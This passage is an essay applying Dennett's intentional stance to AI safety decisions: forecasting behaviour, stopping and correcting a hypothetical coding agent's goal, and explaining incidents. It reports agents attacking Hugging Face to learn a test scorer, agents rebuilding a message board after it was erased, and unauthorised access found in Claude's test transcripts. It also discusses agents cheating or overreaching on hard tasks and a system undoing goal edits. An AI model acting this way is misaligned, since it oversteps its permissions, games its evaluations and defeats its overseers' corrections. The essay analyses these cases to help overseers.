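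An observer can also use prediction to rank the attributions that survive, but the ranking depends on how much work the observer can put in. Dennett describes two gamblers, Jones and Brown, who bet on the next item in a series. Jones uses a simple pattern and allows for many errors. Brown has found a further pattern in those errors, so he makes fewer mistakes but has to work much harder. Both can get rich. Record-following resembles Jones's method, and a component-level description with detailed figures on the model resembles Brown's.

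Sometimes two goal attributions predict a system's behavior equally well, so predictive success can't decide between them. Dennett considers two people who agree exactly on what a machine will do but interpret it as running different programs, so they disagree about which of its outputs are errors. In the 200-module job, suppose module 57 passes its test but fails on other inputs, and later sessions leave it alone. One observer thinks the system aims to make the tests pass and counts this as a success. Another thinks it aims for the correct program described in the objective file and counts this as a lapse. The second observer's predictions already allowed for such lapses, and the two observers give the same probabilities throughout.

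Rival interpretations can be equally good overall even when they disagree about important cases. In another of Dennett's examples, Brown and Jones interpret a woman called Ella, and only Brown predicts that she will take her own life. If she does, Jones may still have been right just as often elsewhere, with no pattern in their errors that would help either of them improve. Dennett concludes that both interpretations can describe real patterns and that no deeper fact makes one of them the true account of her mind. An observer who cares most about one kind of case still has a practical reason to prefer one interpretation, particularly if nobody has seen such a case before.

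Dennett would treat the goal of the 200-module job in the same way. He would say that someone who knows how the system responds to every edit, crash and change of model, and how much effort each description takes, has nothing more to learn about where the goal really is. A realist can reply that it still matters whether the planner is a neural network or an enormous table. An engineer could find out by inspecting the planner, but the answer wouldn't change any prediction about which modules get converted, because the two behave identically.

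## What safety decisions need beyond a good prediction

Knowing what is inside the planner would not improve the predictions of an observer who had a table of its response to every possible input, but no real observer has such a table. The engineer who runs the 200-module job has 120 sessions and perhaps a few tests, and most safety decisions concern cases outside that sample. The engineer may need to forecast what the system will do with new permissions, stop it, change its goal, or explain an accident. A goal description helps with each of these tasks but leaves out facts the engineer needs.

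### Forecasting behaviour in new conditions

*Intuitions about goal-directed behavior* compares two programs that play tic-tac-toe. The first reads the rules and searches for the best move, while the second looks up its move in a table that covers every position. They play identically, so "it will try to win" predicts both equally well. If the rules are reversed so that three in a row loses, the first program starts to avoid three in a row, but the second keeps lining up its marks.

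In a 2021 comment on *Grokking the Intentional Stance*, the AI safety researcher Rohin Shah objected to a common argument about AI risk. In this argument, an AI system will behave in a new way once people deploy it, and this will lead to human extinction. The usual explanation for the new behavior is that the system will be an agent with the wrong goal. But if "agent" means only that the intentional stance predicts the system reliably, someone still has to explain why the stance would stay reliable in the new situation. Its successes all come from observed cases, and none of those involved human extinction.

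Shah concluded that anyone who accepts this definition should decide that AI risk "wasn't actually about agency". The argument for AI risk would then need another basis, such as details of how the system works, trends in the behaviour of earlier systems, or the kinds of solution that training tends to produce.

The 200-module job has the same gap. Suppose the engineer is about to let the planner change the tests for the first time. The 120 sessions fit the goal of a working program (A) and the goal of passing tests (B) equally well, so any confidence in A must come from elsewhere, such as how the developer trained the model.

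*Power-seeking can be probable and predictive for trained agents* (2023) fills the gap by assuming that training picks at random, with equal chances, from all the goals compatible with the rewards an agent received in training. The paper calls this a simplification, and the resulting probabilities depend on how the goals are listed. If the list contains only A and B, each has a probability of 1/2. But B could mean making every test pass or leaving no test that fails, and these goals differ once the planner can delete tests. Listing them separately lowers the probability of A to 1/3 without any new evidence about the system.

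The post's author, jbkjr, replied to Shah that we can also require an intentional description to predict well in new conditions. Such a description has to match the actual causes of the behaviour as closely as possible, which requires assumptions about the system's architecture and training. In jbkjr's view, these assumptions explain why the description will generalise, but they don't replace the stance as an account of what "agent" means. jbkjr added that the failures people worry about would look goal-directed to us. Shah answered, "I agree with all of that."

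We therefore use the intentional stance to define what we fear, and facts about mechanism to judge when to expect it. For tic-tac-toe, the decisive fact is whether the program reads the rules. For the 200-module job, one such fact is which files the fixed prompt puts into the context, because the planner can't respond to a new condition that never reaches its input.

The philosopher Nick Bostrom's thesis of instrumental convergence, the best-known argument for expecting dangerous behaviour from many different goals, also depends on such facts. It holds that some intermediate aims, such as staying in operation and acquiring resources, help with a wide range of final goals. This supports a forecast without knowledge of the exact goal only if the goal is large enough for extra resources to help, and the system notices that they would help and pursues them even to extremes.

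A system with a goal may still understand its own place in the world badly, plan only one step ahead, follow fixed rules instead of judging plans by their results, care only about nearby effects, or repeat a failing plan instead of revising it. If it has many parts, they may not work toward a single plan. The 200-module job revises its work after a failed test, but each session plans for one module, and more power than the job already has would do little to help it reach its goal of "all 200 modules in TypeScript".

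Knowing that a system has a modest task is only limited reassurance. Some people pursue aims that cover the whole world and several centuries, although evolution never selected anyone for results on that scale. A goal learned in small training tasks might grow in the same way. But systems may learn to plan over long periods only if training rewards it. People could also give a system power that it never sought. A trading program might accumulate a fortune without understanding what money can do. A forecaster who considered only the program's goals would miss this risk.

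### Stopping the job and correcting its goal

In a later review of the same post, Alex Flint complained that the intentional stance doesn't tell anyone what to do about AI risk. His complaint makes sense when somebody has to stop a running system.

Suppose the client cancels the 200-module job after module 120, while the harness is running. The server also has a scheduler that checks every hour whether the harness is running and restarts it if it isn't.

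| Step | What happens next | How long the work stops |
|---|---|---|
| End the current session | Tests still fail, so the harness opens another session | Seconds |
| End the harness process | The scheduler restarts it | Up to an hour |
| Delete the objective file | The next session probably infers the objective from the checklist and tests | Not at all |
| Replace the planner | The new model reads the same folder and continues | Not at all |
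| Turn off the scheduler, then end the harness | No session opens, and the files stay as they are | Until a person restarts it |
| Turn off the scheduler, end the harness, and delete the folder and all copies | Nothing remains to resume | For good, but the 120 finished modules are lost |

The component-level description directly identifies the scheduler, while the goal descriptions are more likely to mislead here. Someone who thinks the planner wants the job done might replace the planner, and someone who thinks the goal is in the objective file might delete the file. The planner and the file both shape the work, but the work would continue after either change.

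A comment by Chris Leong on *Grokking the Intentional Stance* describes a metal ball that seems to be an agent because a magnet controls it. Someone might predict the ball's path well by assuming that it wants to reach the other side of the table. But to stop it, they would do better to remove the magnet than to replace the ball.

The engineer could also write "Stop all work" in the objective file. If the record-following hypothesis is right, each session would then convert nothing, but the company would still pay for every session the harness opened.

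The goal description is most useful as a prompt to keep looking. An engineer who assumes that the system will get back to work somehow will search for a second scheduler, a copy on another server, or a colleague who restarts dead jobs out of habit. Suppose there are five such routes and the engineer has a 90% chance of finding each one, independently of the others (invented figures). The chance of finding all five is

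0.9⁵ = 0.59

Disabling everything on the list is therefore not enough, and the engineer should also watch for new activity. How long to watch depends on the components. An afternoon without activity is good evidence that no hourly restart remains, but it can't rule out a weekly one.

Correcting a goal takes different steps from stopping the work. If the client wants 150 modules instead of 200, ending the process leaves the old goal in the record, and the job would resume with it. Deleting the objective file makes matters worse, because the best remaining guide to what the engineer wants would be the checklist and tests, which still cover 200 modules. A new planner would read the same record and might inherit any drift in the finished work, as some models did in the trading simulation.

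An engineer can stop a stateless planner from restoring the old goal by editing the records completely, without deleting the project. If other records have changed since an edit, putting the old wording back does not fully undo it, as the residue after Tallam's reverted edit showed.

The engineer should also turn off the scheduler and the harness before editing the files, then restart the work. If the engineer edits the files during a session, the old objective is already in that session's context. The planner may then finish its module and save an old version of the checklist over the new one, which would look like a defence of the old goal. An engineer wouldn't learn this order from a goal description without also knowing that each session keeps the text it has already read.

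A goal description suggests how to check the correction. The engineer can see whether the job stops after module 150 and whether the objective file still has its new text a day later. Both checks would reveal a repair or a leftover record, even one the engineer hadn't thought of.

### Explaining an incident

In July 2026, OpenAI ran tens of thousands of AI agents on a cybersecurity test. About 700 of them took part in an attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. OpenAI had meant to isolate the agents from one another, but about 1,200 of them communicated through a shared message board. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) presents the findings of investigators from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, and Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation.

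The investigators attributed a fairly specific motive to the agents, which was to learn how the test's automatic scorer worked. They analysed 100 agents that had joined the attack during its busiest hour and found that 97 showed an interest in the scorer, 89 in finding solutions or records of other runs, and 21 in helping other agents. When they assigned each agent one main motive, it was the scorer for about 60% and solutions or records for about 30%. *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, a short summary by one of the investigators (Greenblatt, 2026), also lists the scorer as the most common motive and adds that agents only rarely seemed motivated to deceive humans.

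The evidence was a large set of transcripts that included the agents' written reasoning. This is better than inferring a motive from actions alone, but the figures are rough. AI agents running GPT-5.6 Sol classified the transcripts, and the investigators had no time to check the results in detail. The investigators also found it hard to separate the two leading motives, since an agent might look for records of other runs to learn about the scorer. GPT-5.6 Sol also accounted for about 5% of the agents in the attack. METR warned that the model often adopted the point of view of the agent whose transcript it was reading, and couldn't rule out that some of the model's analysis was deliberately misleading.

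Even if the attribution is correct, an interest in the scorer doesn't explain why this test led to an attack when many others hadn't. For that, the investigators needed facts about the set-up:

- Many of the tasks were impossible to complete in the intended way, by the test developers' own estimate 30 to 40% of them. OpenAI's agents often began looking for ways to cheat after receiving one of these.
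- Agents that were supposed to work separately used the same piece of internal software, which made contact between them possible.
- OpenAI launched a very large number of agents at once, and some had budgets that let them run for days.
- The agents believed that the scorer would check how they had reached their answers. They got this idea from a paper about the test, but OpenAI's version didn't include the check.

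Dennett's procedure requires a false belief to have a special history, which in this case was a paper that described a different set-up. Anyone who assumed that the agents knew how OpenAI would score them couldn't have explained their interest in the scorer. But reading the agents' reasoning would show only what they believed. To learn that the belief was false, the investigators had to find out how OpenAI had configured the test.

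The agents' motives also don't fully explain why the attack ended. Activity fell sharply on 12 July, when a large share of the agents stopped running at the same moment. The investigators think that some outside process probably ended them. METR thinks that a lack of useful results also contributed to the fall, so the agents may have lost interest as well.

The incident also shows a limit to clearing traces. Agents had been leaving one another messages before the attack, and on 6 July OpenAI switched to a fresh copy of the shared software, which erased the messages. It restarted its experiments the next day, and by 8 July agents had set up a new message board. Whatever led them to communicate was apparently still present, perhaps in the models' weights, the design of the test, or both. In the 200-module job, deleting the folder would remove the goal but not the model's tendency to continue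 unfinished work, so the same model would probably behave similarly if given a similar folder.

An explanation of one incident may also be a poor basis for the next decision. The investigators' agreement with OpenAI did not cover whether the behaviour was part of a broader pattern, whether the agents would have done worse in other circumstances, or how the behaviour arose in training. One researcher mentioned that agents had learned in training to collaborate in certain cases, which could account for their willingness to help each other, but this was outside the scope of the investigation. A company deciding whether to use the model again would need those answers more than the motive. On the blog Planned Obsolescence, one of the investigators called the incident "absolutely wild" and discussed what had been surprising about it, so a motive that seems clear afterwards wasn't enough to make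 the events predictable.

Investigators may not even have all the relevant records. Anthropic (2026) searched about 141,000 transcripts from cybersecurity tests in which it thought Claude might have had internet access, and found three cases of unauthorised access to other organisations' systems. The search missed another set of tests with internet access, and the transcripts of those tests contained a fourth case. Anthropic needed to know which test environments had an internet connection, a fact about components, before anyone could ask about motives.

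### The costs of being wrong

An engineer who edits the goal of the 200-module job can wrongly expect a system that just follows the record to resist the edit, or can assume that a system will follow the new record when it will undo the edit.

The engineer can choose precautions before knowing which description is right. Let *p* be the probability that the system will undo the edit, *L* the loss if it does so unnoticed, and *c* the cost of precautions that would prevent this. The precautions are worth taking if

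*p* × *L* > *c*, or *p* > *c* / *L*

Suppose, with invented figures, that precautions take two days of work and an unnoticed reversal would waste 100 days. The precautions are then worthwhile if *p*, the probability of such a reversal, is above 2%. For a system that controls a power grid, the loss *L* would be far larger, so even a very small *p* would justify them. This is the strongest argument for acting on the goal description early. The formula doesn't depend on whether the system really has a goal, a philosophical question that Dennett would answer by looking at predictive success.

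The goal description is also more useful during an emergency, when even an engineer with access to the harness code may not have time to read that code.

The formula hides some of the harm a false alarm can do, because the best precautions against one kind of system can be harmful with the other. With a record-following system, the engineer should explain the edit clearly in the record, so that later sessions don't mistake it for an error. With a system that guards its goal, the same explanation would show the system what to undo. An engineer who mistakes a record-following system for one that guards its goal might therefore edit the files without comment. A later session that finds two conflicting records might then restore the old one, which is what the precaution was supposed to prevent.

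Suspicion can also become impossible to correct, because an engineer who sees the system leave the new objective alone can always decide that it is waiting for a better time to act.

An engineer who looks for a motive may also overlook a cause outside the model. They might spend a week testing the model's loyalty when the harness is still running because of 50 leftover tests.

The opposite mistake can do far more harm, because some losses are permanent. An engineer who trusts the record may not check whether the edit lasted. A capable system that defended its old goal could meanwhile make the next correction harder. The experiments on edited goals don't show a stateless planner doing this across sessions, but few of them gave a model both a real reason and a real opportunity to do it.

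Record-following doesn't make a system safe, either. It gives great power to anyone who can write to the record, including an intruder. A planner can also pursue a recorded task by unauthorised means. In a progress report from June, METR (2026) found that agents facing hard tasks routinely took deceptive or overreaching actions to complete them. METR based this finding on real incidents and also considered the incentives that companies' training methods create. Such an agent might accept a shorter checklist and still cheat to finish it.

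Some precautions work under either description. The engineer can keep the objective where the planner can read it but not change it, put the off switch outside the planner's reach, and have a separate program report any change to the files. These measures don't require hiding anything from a cooperative system, so they are sensible first steps while the attribution is uncertain. Hiding information from the system or replacing the model should wait for better evidence.

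The engineer can get some of that evidence by editing copies of the job. However, a system that undoes 2% of edits would have a 36% chance of undoing none in 50 copies. Getting that chance below 5% would take 149 copies. The copies would also have to match the real job in every respect that matters. If the real planner can reach the scheduler and the planners in the copies can't, the engineer would still have to answer Shah's question about why the prediction should still hold, even after 149 copies with no edits undone.
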